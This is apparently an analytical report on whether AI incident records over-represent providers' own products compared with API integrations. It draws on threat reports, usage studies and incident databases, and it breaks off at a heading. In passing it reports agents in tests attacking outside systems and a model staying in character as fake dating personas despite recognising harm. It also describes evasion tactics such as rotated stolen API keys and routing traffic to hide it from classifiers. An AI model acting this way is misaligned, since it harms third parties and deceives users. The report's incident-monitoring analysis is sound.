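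OpenAI may not have had to report the incident in which agents filled a dormant wiki with messages. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and the messages hardly amount to serious harm to property. Some of the agents also tried to exploit security flaws in the site, which could count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, but it is doubtful that the attempts were serious enough. If Hennis is right, some official reports describe events below the legal threshold, while a death linked to a pharmacy's app could go unreported.

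The Commission doesn't seem to know how complete the reports it receives are. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. Three days later, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the Commission had received reports but had no overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said that it had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing.

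Her remarks were about agents that escaped from the companies' own tests. If providers miss incidents there, they probably miss more in products they don't run.

As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have published how many reports it has received. It also does not appear to have confirmed receiving any about a death or an integrator's product, though it may have received some. Signatories submit reports under the Act's confidentiality rules, so the reports themselves may never become public.

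A published total would be hard to interpret in any case. Signatories may cover several similar incidents in one report, so 20 reports could describe 20 incidents or 200. None of the nine parts of a report is for recording how the user reached the model. The signatory might mention in the chain of events that the woman used a pharmacy's app, but the AI Office would have to read each report for such details and count them to know how many incidents came from integrations.

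## What the incident record contains, by route

The reports that providers file with the AI Office are confidential, so outsiders who want to know whether the incident record is skewed toward providers' own products have to use public sources. The main ones are providers' threat reports, their disclosures about tests that went wrong, their figures on banned accounts, and databases that others compile from the news. These cases are hard to sort by route because the companies that know the route often don't disclose it.

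### How to sort the cases

The counts below rely on what the provider states about each case and use six categories.

- **First-party product:** the provider names its own app, its own coding agent or a subscription.
- **Internal test or training run:** the model was working for the provider, and there was no customer.
- **Direct API:** the offender's own software or a stolen API key sent the requests.
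- **Third-party product:** people used the model through a service that somebody else ran for them.
- **Cloud reseller:** the requests went through a service such as Amazon Bedrock.
- **Not stated:** everything else.

The word "account" doesn't show whether a case involved a first-party product or the API, because Anthropic uses it both for people who chat with Claude and for people whose programs call the API. The use of a proxy doesn't show this either, because proxies pass other people's requests to the model through their own accounts, which may be subscriptions or API accounts. Claude Code counts as a first-party product, although Anthropic could have seen much less of an offender's activity if they signed in through a cloud company.

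The category describes how the offender reached the model, which may have little to do with where the harm occurs. For example, a Claude subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, used Claude to write surveillance software for Mali's state intelligence service. The software covers roughly 25 million SIM cards. This is a first-party case, but banning the subscriber did not affect the software, which runs on local models.

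### Threat reports from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, fake news sites and weapons software. It contains 44 cases, counting separately each of the seven Chinese AI companies that Anthropic accuses of harvesting Claude's answers to train their own models.

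OpenAI's reports are shorter and more frequent. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), from February, covers seven cases, and *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* added two in June. An August report covered one more, a fake Israeli think tank run from Russia, according to Tom's Hardware (*OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank*). The October report covered a Russian and an Iranian campaign (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

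| Route | Anthropic, September 2026 | OpenAI, four reports of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First-party product | 8 | 11 |
| First-party product and API together | 0 | 1 |
| Direct API | 4 | 0 |
| Third-party product | 5 | 0 |
| Cloud reseller | 0 | 0 |
| Internal test or training run | 0 | 0 |
| Not stated | 27 | 0 |
| Total | 44 | 12 |

OpenAI's column looks like strong evidence of a skew toward first-party products, since all 12 cases involved ChatGPT accounts and only one, a romance scam run from Cambodia, also involved an API customer. Anthropic's column doesn't support any such conclusion, because 27 of its 44 cases have no stated route. The first-party share could be anywhere from 18% (8 cases), if none of those 27 came through a first-party product, to 80% (35 cases), if all of them did. Among the 17 cases with a stated route, slightly fewer than half are first-party.

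Some of the classifications are also debatable. Five of Anthropic's eight first-party cases are classified that way because the offender used Claude Code, but Anthropic doesn't say how any of these offenders signed in. One of the five third-party cases involved Viktor, an agent platform shared by people linked to an Iranian opposition group, and Anthropic doesn't make clear who ran the platform.

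Google is missing from the table because its reports are harder to count by route. *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025), from Google's Threat Intelligence Group, arranges its findings by country and type of attacker, and limits its study of state-backed groups to the Gemini web application. A count by route would therefore put every finding under first-party products, even if attackers were also using Google's API.

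### Why ChatGPT dominates OpenAI's cases

Influence operations allow a fairer comparison, because each company described nine of them. OpenAI linked all nine to ChatGPT accounts. Anthropic linked one to Claude Code, one to its API and one to Viktor, and did not state the route for the other six. The work was similar in both sets, mostly writing posts and articles for fake outlets or fake people. The offenders may have used the two companies' products differently, or OpenAI may name the product more often.

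People also tell a chat app things that a provider might never learn from an API request. In the Cambodian scam, OpenAI found workers who gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice. Another user, linked to Chinese law enforcement, asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and ChatGPT refused. The same user later asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. That request alerted OpenAI to the operation, which had apparently gone ahead without its models.

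OpenAI learned of the Russian campaign in the October report in a similar way, at least in part. The campaign's operators used ChatGPT to write internal reports that mentioned the front organisation at its centre, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. Such reports can also mislead, because the operators had ChatGPT look for local events they could claim as their own work, whether or not they had played any part.

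API traffic can reveal a program's purpose as clearly as a chat history can when the offender is careless. A single operator in Bangladesh ran a program called "fake_news_3.py", which asked Claude for 15 headlines, three false stories and 15 image prompts at a time. The operator also wrote that "no one knows the news is fake".

OpenAI's ChatGPT cases may therefore reflect better evidence of intent as well as more misuse. A request for a cheerful paragraph about electricity prices looks the same whether it comes from a newspaper or a propaganda office. If a chat user also mentions a deadline from a boss in Moscow, the investigator has a lead. This difference in what a provider can observe would depend on how people talk to a product as well as on what the provider stores.

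The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it has found and warns that they aren't typical misuse. OpenAI disrupted more than 40 malicious networks between early 2024 and August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Neither set is a random sample, so adding a margin of error to the percentages above would imply a precision they don't have.

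### The integrators that are missing

At least four of Anthropic's five third-party cases involve products whose operators were breaking the rules. The case that affected the most people was a network of more than 20 dating apps from a studio based in China. About three in four profiles were Claude presented as a real person. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these personas talking to at least 25,000 people, who paid for messages and matches with in-app coins. The studio also recruited real people to handle video calls, so that users would believe the fake profiles were real.

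Anthropic could see these conversations, but the system prompt looked like that of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation showed that the person was paying to talk to somebody they believed was real. In a small number of the conversations Anthropic sampled, including some with users who disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. Someone who felt cheated would probably have complained to Apple, Google or an app with a name like Luma or Kira, none of which would have pointed them to Anthropic.

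Another case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic found that the request would normally have gone through a platform serving dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Claude isn't available. The platform hid its content by using a service with zero data retention, so Anthropic may have discovered it because this request took an unusual path. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days, and the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention.

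Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days, according to Anthropic. The customers thought Kimi was answering. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of doing the same with some requests from coding tools. If one of those answers had damaged a customer's files, the customer would have blamed Kimi or DeepSeek, and so would anyone who recorded the damage in an incident database.

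None of the 44 cases clearly involves an honest integrator whose product accidentally harmed someone. Anthropic's report has nothing like the pharmacy's app that gives bad advice about painkillers. But it has no such accident in Claude's own app either, because the investigations it describes look for deliberate misuse. The absence of accidents in integrators' products is therefore not evidence of skew. Threat reports can help compare routes for crime and espionage, but they contain almost nothing about the kinds of harm that would most worry a hospital.

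### Who noticed first

Anthropic states how 14 of its 44 cases were discovered. Its own detectors or investigations found 12, and two began with a tip. The origin of the other 30 is unclear, because phrases such as "we identified" or "we detected" could also describe a case that somebody else reported first. In OpenAI's February report, one of the seven cases began with a lead from Meta, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it found the others.

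| First sign of the case | Anthropic, September 2026 | OpenAI, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's own detection or investigation | 12 | 0 |
| Tip from outside | 2 | 1 |
| Not stated | 30 | 6 |

The nine influence operations Anthropic reported are the most useful group here because Anthropic says how it learned of each one. It found seven through its own work, and the other two came from outside tips. INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner, which investigate Russian influence, alerted it to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. OpenAI, after seeing repeat offenders on its own platform, sent a tip that led Anthropic to an account writing fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics. In both cases, the outsiders had seen a part of the operation that Anthropic couldn't.

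Even when an outside warning exists, it may not be what prompted the investigation. The FBI and at least one impersonated law firm warned the public about fake lawyers who promised to recover scam victims' money. OpenAI mentions these warnings when it describes the case but doesn't say whether they led it to the scammers' accounts.

When an attacker uses a stolen API key, a provider that notices the misuse may suspect the key's owner, and a record that names only the account holder would list a victim as the offender. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist spent a month attacking European political parties, media and think tanks with Claude, using only stolen keys. The attacker's software rotated the keys, so its requests were mixed with those of the companies that owned the keys. The attacker breached at least 14 of 42 targets. Three of the four direct-API cases in Anthropic's report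 involved stolen keys.

Outsiders can find API misuse through evidence outside the provider's systems. In April 2025, the security company SentinelOne described AkiraBot, a tool that used OpenAI's API to write spam for the contact forms and chat windows of small businesses. Each request asked for a marketing message about a particular business, which is an ordinary use of an AI model, but SentinelOne had obtained the tool's own files, which recorded successful spam messages to more than 80,000 websites. OpenAI disabled the tool's API key after SentinelOne contacted it.

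Microsoft found SesameOp in July 2025 while investigating a break-in at another organisation, and published its findings that November. SesameOp is a backdoor, a program that lets an attacker control a computer from outside. It used OpenAI's Assistants API to pass messages between the attacker and the infected machine. Microsoft shared its findings with OpenAI, which disabled the API key and the account. OpenAI found no sign that the account had used its models beyond limited API calls. A classifier for harmful questions and answers would have had nothing to check, so some people would leave SesameOp out of a record of model incidents.

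Outsiders sometimes find harm on the API before the provider announces it, as PIRG did with the talking bear it tested. This also happens with first-party products, as when Adam Raine's parents found his ChatGPT conversations on his own devices. These examples can't show how often it happens. A useful estimate would need a set of API incidents collected without the provider's help, and the provider would have to say which of them it already knew about. No such study seems to exist.

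### Agents that broke out of tests

The most famous agent incidents of 2026 happened in tests, with no customer or end user, so they belong in a separate table.

| Incident | Category | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, July | Internal test | Hugging Face |
| Claude Mythos 5 uploads a malicious software package | Internal test | Anthropic, in a review of its records |
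| An Anthropic research model attacks outside systems | Internal test | Anthropic, in the same review |
| Claude Opus 4.7 attacks a company's website in four runs | Internal test | Anthropic, in the same review |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 accesses outside systems, January | Internal test | Anthropic, in August |
| A Meta model hacks a company | Internal test | Not coded |
| A Google model, during a test | Internal test | Not coded |
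| OpenAI agents probe a Medicare portal | Probably a test or training run | Not coded |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report on the incident. So the victim noticed first, even though OpenAI ran the agents and the test. The last three rows have no entry for discovery because the available evidence doesn't support one.

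Classifying Anthropic's four test incidents under first-party products would raise its first-party count from 8 of 44 (18%) to 12 of 48 (25%), without making Claude's users any less safe.

There are also fewer separate causes than incidents. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration left Claude connected to the real internet. The Next Web had earlier linked breaches at three AI companies to a single vendor. A mistake in one supplier's test environment can therefore appear in the record as a problem at several companies.

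### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts to find its four incidents, according to The Next Web. An initial pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for closer review. Anthropic examined what had happened using its own models and interpretability tools, which look at a model's internal workings. It disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July 2026. It did not discover the fourth, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 had accessed other organisations' systems in January, until August.

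This is the best evidence so far that stored logs can reveal harm that nobody has reported. As far as the public account shows, Anthropic had not learned of the January incident from any complaint, lawsuit or newspaper article. If Anthropic had deleted the transcripts after 30 days, as it does with unflagged business traffic on its most capable models, they would have been gone by early March.

But the search was looking for something that leaves clear traces. When a model reaches a real website, the website's response appears in the transcript. The transcript may not show any harm if a patient takes the wrong dose. A search of the same size for medical harm would produce a long list of doubtful advice, and someone would still have to find the patients to learn whether the advice had harmed them.

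The Next Web doesn't specify whether the 481 million transcripts came only from tests or also included customers' traffic. Four incidents in 481 million is about one in 120 million, but that figure can't be used as any product's incident rate. If most of the transcripts were ordinary customer chats, they had little chance of containing an escape from a cybersecurity test.

For its threat report, Anthropic also searched 30 days of customer activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 biology research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have had harmful uses. Customers had presumably not reported any of these, so large searches can add to the record for customer traffic too, but only on routes where the provider has the text. If a provider searches its own products and lacks the text from other clouds, each search will increase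 the first-party share of its record, even if the search is honest and well designed.

The Next Web points out that few developers could run a search on this scale, so two providers with equally dangerous models could have very different incident records because only one of them ran such a search.

### Bans and child-safety reports

Providers also publish larger totals. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for violating the cyber-related parts of its policy, having found them through automated safeguards and investigations. It analysed these accounts and argued that dangerous attackers now differ from the rest more in how well they organise AI agents than in technical skill. The analysis is useful to defenders, but the total can't be used to compare routes.

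Even if a total were split by route, it would be hard to interpret, because the number of people behind an account varies. The operator in Bangladesh used 29 accounts to do one person's work. Moonshot used a network of 5,380, according to Anthropic. On the API, a single account can belong to a homework app with 40,000 pupils. A provider that banned 29 chat accounts and one API customer might therefore have stopped one person using chat and cut off thousands who relied on the API customer's product.

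Some reports don't even give the total number of accounts. CNA noted that OpenAI didn't disclose in its October report how many accounts were behind the Russian and Iranian campaigns.

Child-safety reports are easier to count because US companies send them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. OpenAI sent 75,027 in the first half of 2025, up from 947 in the first half of 2024, *Wired* reported in December 2025. The company-wide figure doesn't separate ChatGPT from the API. OpenAI attributed the rise partly to user growth and new image-upload features. It had also increased its capacity to review reports, and with all these changes, the 79-fold increase can't be used to measure how much more abuse there was.

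These reports may still be the figure that route affects least, because OpenAI can examine images that may show child sexual abuse even under zero data retention. If OpenAI published separate figures for ChatGPT and the API, readers could compare the two in a rare case where the company can see both well. Cloud resellers would still need separate treatment.

### Public databases and famous names

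The AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, collects news stories and other public reports and groups them by incident. Its entries have separate fields for an AI system's alleged developer and its alleged deployer, so an editor can record that OpenAI developed the model in the talking bear and that FoloToy sold the bear. In principle, researchers could use these fields to count incidents by route.

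To record the developer correctly, the editor has to know whose model was in the product. Replit did not name a model in its apology for the deleted database, so an editor working from the apology could reasonably enter Replit as both developer and deployer. A harm in ChatGPT would likewise have OpenAI in both fields. Counting all matching names as first-party incidents would therefore include some integrations, and the error would grow if the press identified fewer models.

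There appears to be no published count of how often the database leaves the underlying model unnamed, so it isn't possible to correct for this. A researcher could produce one, though it would be tedious, by reading the original articles for every incident since 2023 that involved a chatbot or an agent and noting whether any of them named the model, the product and the route. The route would probably be missing most often, since even a careful reporter has little reason to ask whether an app uses Bedrock.

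The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor finds cases by automatically processing news articles. It can cover far more articles than a few editors could read, but an incident that never makes the news is unlikely to be included. The monitor doesn't appear to have separate fields for developer and deployer, as the AI Incident Database does. A search for a company's name could return articles in which the company made the model, owned the product, or was only quoted.

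*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth et al., 2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that some uncertainty in the records is unavoidable, including about causes, the extent of harm and the technical details of the systems. It also suggested ways for editors to record this uncertainty. The study dealt with classifying incidents already in the database and didn't measure how many incidents in each kind of product never reached it. No later study appears to have measured this by route.

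Both databases depend heavily on the press, and journalists have good reasons to favor stories about well-known products. Millions of readers use ChatGPT and want to know whether it's safe. Far fewer have heard of the Kira dating app, let alone the company whose model might be answering its users' messages. Even if journalists learned of every harm in both products, ChatGPT would probably get more articles.

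Press interest and poor visibility can produce the same imbalance, but their effects should differ for well-known integrators. If press interest is the main cause, an accident in a bank's assistant or a big retailer's chatbot should get plenty of coverage even though the model belongs to someone else. If the main cause is that the model is hard to trace, the databases should list those accidents under the bank's or retailer's name, with the developer missing or wrong. Replit's deletion of Jason Lemkin's database fits both explanations. Lemkin had a large audience, so the story spread quickly, but the blame fell mostly on Replit.

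## How use differs between routes

The public databases can't supply a harm rate for integrations, partly because outsiders don't know how much the integrations are used. One shortcut is to measure the rate in a provider's own products, where the provider can see the most, and assume it also holds elsewhere. For example, if one in a million conversations in Claude's chat app led to serious harm, someone might assume the same rate for a pharmacy's app built on Claude.

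This works only if both products have similar users who do similar things under similar safeguards. Usage studies can check parts of that assumption, but few people can carry them out. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), a handful of AI companies hold most data on real use, and the public datasets that outsiders can study freely skew toward casual use.

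### Claude's chat app and Anthropic's API

Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports on what people do with Claude. Anthropic samples anonymised transcripts and has Claude answer set questions about each one, such as whether the task was for work. Anthropic calls a use automated when Claude does the task with little input from the user, as in "translate this document", and augmented when the user and Claude work on it together. In September 2025, Anthropic compared its chat app, Claude.ai, with its API for the first time. It found that 77% of business uses on the API were automated, against about 50% of uses in the chat app.

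Subject matter differed less. Coding made up about 44% of API traffic and 36% of Claude.ai use, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*. API customers used Claude more for office administration, while chat users used it more for education and writing.

Anthropic published three more editions in 2026. The January edition uses data from November 2025, the March edition uses data from 5 to 12 February, and the June edition, the newest, covers the spring.

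| Edition | Claude.ai | Anthropic's API |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | About 50% automated; 36% coding | 77% automated; 44% coding |
| January 2026 | 52% augmented; 35% personal use | Mostly automated |
| March 2026 | 53% augmented; 42% personal use; 35% coding | Automated share fell sharply |
| June 2026 (chat app and Cowork, an agent for office work) | Personal use about 35% on weekdays, just under 50% at weekends | Less personal use than in the chat app |

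The API column includes both third-party products and one of Anthropic's own, so it does not measure integrations alone. Anthropic calls this traffic "first-party API", meaning that customers reach the model through Anthropic and not through a reseller such as Amazon Bedrock. Many of those customers are integrators, whose products account for the third-party traffic. Anthropic's own product is Claude Code, which makes up a growing share of the column, according to The Decoder's report on the March edition.

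Claude Code also splits a coding job into many small API calls, and Anthropic's method labels each call as a separate task, which makes changes over time hard to interpret. PPC Land attributes the fall in the API's automated share to a shift in how workflows are classified, so the fall doesn't show that integrators now supervise the model more closely. Claude Code probably distorts the September 2025 comparison less, but that comparison is now more than a year old.

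"Automated" also describes only the exchange with the model, not what happens around it. Suppose a clerk at an insurance company presses a button marked "summarise claim". The integrator's software sends one complete instruction, Claude returns a summary, and the clerk checks every line against the file. The request would probably count as automated even though the clerk checked the summary. The same limitation applies to Anthropic's study of agent tool calls.

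The figures on personal use are a better guide to which harms to expect. In the June edition, Anthropic found that weekend conversations in the chat app and Cowork shift from business letters and slide decks toward emotional support, medical questions and investment advice. A harm rate from the chat app reflects that mixture. Most API products probably have fewer such conversations, but a health app may have almost nothing else. An average harm rate for all API traffic would be too high for an invoicing tool and could be far too low for the health app.

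Users also differ, even between two products from the same company. Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to their sessions. After accounting for occupation, it found that the share of sessions that took place in Claude Code was 6.3 percentage points lower for women than for men. Anthropic could not send such a survey to people who use another company's product built on its API, such as families who own a talking toy.

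### Coding, companionship and role-play

The largest study of ChatGPT covers only consumer use. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) applied automated classifiers to about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% over that period. Computer programming accounted for only 4.2% of messages, relationships and personal reflection for 1.9%, and games and role-play for 0.4%.

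Use is very different at OpenRouter, a gateway to models from many companies. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed OpenRouter traffic totalling 100 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Open models, which anyone can download and run, accounted for about 30% of all tokens. Role-play made up 52% of the open-model tokens and programming 15 to 20%, according to a summary by Empirical Economics of AI. Role-play with open models alone was therefore about 16% of OpenRouter's traffic (0.52 × 0.30).

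The 16% figure for role-play in integrations counts tokens, while the 0.4% figure for ChatGPT counts messages, so they don't show that role-play is 40 times as common in integrations. Counting tokens could make role-play look less common than it is. For example, if a gateway handled 10 coding requests of 20,000 tokens each (about the average length of a programming prompt on OpenRouter) and 90 role-play requests of 2,000 tokens each, role-play would make up 90% of the requests but only 47% of the tokens.

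Use also differs between models. On OpenRouter, role-play dominated the traffic of the Chinese company DeepSeek, but not that of the big American providers. Price may be part of the reason, since people who chat with a character for hours every day have good reason to choose a cheap model. OpenRouter's figures are strong evidence that many people use API products for role-play, but weak evidence about how many use Claude or GPT models for it. The role-play category also includes games and interactive fiction, so the figures aren't a count of people with an AI companion.

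OpenRouter's customers aren't typical integrators either. A gateway is more useful to a hobbyist who wants to try six models than to a bank that has a contract with OpenAI. The customer base also changed during the study, with Asia's share of use growing from 13% to 31%.

All three studies report coding, but they measure it differently. Anthropic reports it as a share of conversations or API traffic, OpenAI's study counts messages, and OpenRouter's counts tokens. The gap between 36% on Claude.ai and 4.2% in ChatGPT is too large for different definitions alone to explain, and Claude does attract programmers, but subtracting one figure from the other doesn't show how many more it has.

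### The same model in different products

The same model could also give the same person different answers to the same question in two products, because the products have different system prompts, filters and tools.

A direct test would ask the chat app, the bare API and an integrator's product the same questions, all with the same version of the model. FoloToy's Kumma teddy bear would have been a good candidate, because repeating PIRG's longer conversations with GPT-4o in ChatGPT could have shown how much FoloToy's setup contributed to the bear's sexual content.

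Such a test needs a fairly large sample. If one product gives a harmful answer in 1% of conversations and another product does so in 2%, researchers need about 2,300 conversations with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A provider could run that many in a day with simulated users. This would be harder for a consumer group testing a talking teddy bear, because a person has to hold each conversation.

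Anthropic's June 2026 edition makes a related comparison, but between two groups of first-party products and of autonomy instead of harm. Claude rated how much freedom it had to make decisions, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher than conversations in the chat app and Cowork. The gap was 0.53 points for scripts and code snippets, and Claude Code scored higher for 26 of 31 types of output.

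The choice of model doesn't explain all of this. Opus models, Anthropic's more capable ones, served 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. When Anthropic compared only conversations that used Sonnet, a gap of 0.26 points remained. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. But this wasn't an experiment, so the gap may also reflect who chooses Claude Code, such as people who already want to hand over a whole task.

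About a third of the 0.37-point difference came from people making different things in the two groups of products, and the rest came from people delegating more when they made the same things. For blog posts, the median chat or Cowork conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt. A person who reads 13 drafts has more chances to notice a false claim about a medicine than a person who reads only the finished post.

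Reweighting the chat app's harm rate for each kind of task to match an integration's mix of tasks may not give an accurate harm rate for the integration. If the harm depended on autonomy, and the integration differed from the chat app as Claude Code does, this correction would capture only a third of the difference. An analyst would also need to know how people work in the integration, which the provider often can't see.

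Instructions can also greatly change a model's behaviour within a single product. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler in replies on the social network X. xAI blamed a faulty update to the code and instructions around the bot rather than the underlying model. Grok on X is a first-party product, so a provider's own system prompt isn't always the safer one.

### How large each route is

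Calculating a harm rate also requires a measure of exposure, the amount of use over which incidents are counted. Providers rarely publish figures for different routes in the same unit. In October 2025, OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT and six billion tokens a minute for its API, so readers can't tell from these figures which route is used more.

The best evidence on the size of the cloud route comes from Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing in October 2026. Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up 48% of its revenue in the first half of the year, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). Total revenue in that half was $16.29 billion, so sales through the three companies came to about $7.8 billion.

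The share of its business that Anthropic can't observe may be smaller than 48%, because that figure may include services that the cloud companies bill for but Anthropic runs itself, such as Claude in Microsoft Foundry. The share could still be large, and the growth since 2023 suggests that a provider can quickly become less able to observe how its model is used as sales move to the clouds.

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay per use, and the rest includes subscriptions, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). This split doesn't separate products built on the API from Anthropic's own, because a company can pay per use for Claude Code. EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* (2026) reports that enterprise clients account for 80% of Anthropic's business, but that figure includes clients who buy Claude's own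 app for their staff.

EMARKETER also forecast that 5.4% of US internet users would use Claude weekly in 2026, compared with 30% for ChatGPT and 21.8% for Gemini. Such a figure is unlikely to include someone who unknowingly talks to Claude in a dating app. Differences in reach make it risky to apply one provider's experience to another. For example, a harm that affects one in a million consumers would turn up much sooner in ChatGPT than in Claude's app.

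Comparing routes by revenue understates the first-party share of use, because it leaves out free users, who are all in first-party products. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent at most $640 million on computing for free access to Claude in the first half of 2026, and $2.38 billion on serving paying customers. Free users could therefore account for up to 21% of the combined cost.

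Subscriptions cause a similar distortion. According to a Reuters Breakingviews account quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic calculates its annualised revenue by adding the last 28 days of pay-per-use sales, multiplied by 13, to monthly subscription income, multiplied by 12. A subscriber who opens the app once a month contributes as much to this figure as one on the same plan who uses it all day, while an API customer's contribution grows with every request.

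Anthropic's own staff are another large group of users who bring in no revenue. At list prices, their use of Claude first exceeded the company's monthly personnel costs (excluding stock) in April 2026, according to *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai, 2026). The value of this use rose more than 250-fold between January and September. An agent can delete the wrong folder for Anthropic's staff as easily as for a customer, but an exposure count based on sales would exclude all internal use.

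The choice of unit can reverse a comparison. In the invented example below, ten people a week suffer some harm on each route. Each coding session uses a million tokens, which is realistic for an agent that makes 70 calls with long prompts.

| | First-party chat app | Coding agent built on the API |
|---|---|---|
| Users per week | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Sessions per week | 3,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Tokens per week | 6 billion | 200 billion |
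| People harmed per week | 10 | 10 |
| Harm per million users | 10 | 500 |
| Harm per million sessions | 3.3 | 50 |
| Harm per billion tokens | 1.7 | 0.05 |

The coding agent looks 50 times as dangerous as the chat app per user, but about 33 times safer per token. Both comparisons are correct, so the choice of unit should depend on the harm. For suicide, it makes sense to count people and how long they use the product, because a person can die only once, however many messages they send. For deleted files, the best unit would be the number of tasks in which an agent had permission to delete something. The published figures on routes don't provide either unit for integrations.

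*Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that five unnamed customers made up roughly 25% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. They are probably not the cloud resellers, since three resellers alone handled 48% of revenue in the first half of the year. If some of the five are integrators, Anthropic could learn a great deal about exposure by asking them how many end users and sessions they have. It would still lack these figures for the many small companion apps, which may matter more for some harms than their revenue suggests.

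### Why integrations might be more harmful, or less

Weaker supervision is a reason to expect more harm in integrations, and the 77% automation figure gives some support to that expectation. PPC Land reports that the March 2026 edition also describes automated trading, in which Claude monitors market positions and proposes investments while people are largely absent from individual interactions. A bad proposal could reach the market before anyone reads it. These figures measure automation, though, and a highly automated system that sorts receipts may never cause harm.

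Companion apps are a more specific concern. OpenRouter's data shows heavy demand for role-play through APIs, and role-play tends to involve long conversations. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 handled at-risk users less well in long conversations than in single messages. An integrator's product may also lack a helpline banner. A higher rate of harm is therefore plausible, but none of this evidence measures it.

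Integrators may also keep using older models because changing a model means testing the product again. Kumma ran on GPT-4o by default in November 2025, three months after OpenAI had released GPT-5. Using an older model can have a large effect on safety. When Anthropic had Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 continue real mental-health conversations, Opus 4.1 did much worse. Providers could use their API logs to measure how many integrators are behind and how far.

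On the other hand, many integrations do one narrow job, which may make some harms less likely. Users of a program that extracts dates from invoices have no reason to ask it about medication. The lower share of personal use on the API supports this argument for emotional and medical harm. It is weak evidence about agents that move money or edit live databases, which can be dangerous even when their job is narrow.

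Professional users may also catch mistakes that a person at home would miss. For example, a pharmacist who reads a draft about painkillers knows that two products can contain the same drug. Most agents in Anthropic's API sample also seemed to have some safeguard, though the study couldn't test whether the safeguards worked. Integrators with a reputation to lose have another reason to add filters and test their products, but there is little data on how many do.

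How well a harm rate from a provider's own product applies to an integration depends on how similar the two are. A harm rate from Claude Code could serve as a first estimate for an independent coding tool that runs the same model with similar permissions, because the users and tasks are alike. The estimate would need a wider range if the tool lets the agent delete files without asking. A rate from Claude's chat app is a much poorer guide to a companion app, where conversations run longer and the character's instructions may discourage the model from ending them. The chat app's rate is almost useless for an automated trading system, because the harm would come from orders that no chat user asks Claude to place.

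## What uneven detection does to risk estimates

Even if a pharmacy's app and a provider's chat app had the same users, tasks and safeguards, their known incidents could differ widely, because people find out about harm more often in one than in the other. A short formula separates this effect from the rest:

R = E × λ × d

R is the expected number of recorded incidents on a route. E is exposure, such as the number of sessions. λ (lambda) is the true rate of incidents per session or per million sessions. The detection probability, d, is the chance that an incident becomes known and someone traces it to the model. The recorded count will usually be a little above or below R by chance.

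*Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (Brennan, Bannick and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual model of under-reporting, in which events happen at an average rate λ, people report each one with probability p, and the average recorded count is λ × p. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) apply the same reasoning to AI. Both warn that raw counts mix up how harmful a system is per use, how much people use it, and how readily they report the harm. Neither paper compares first-party products with integrations.

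### One record, several explanations

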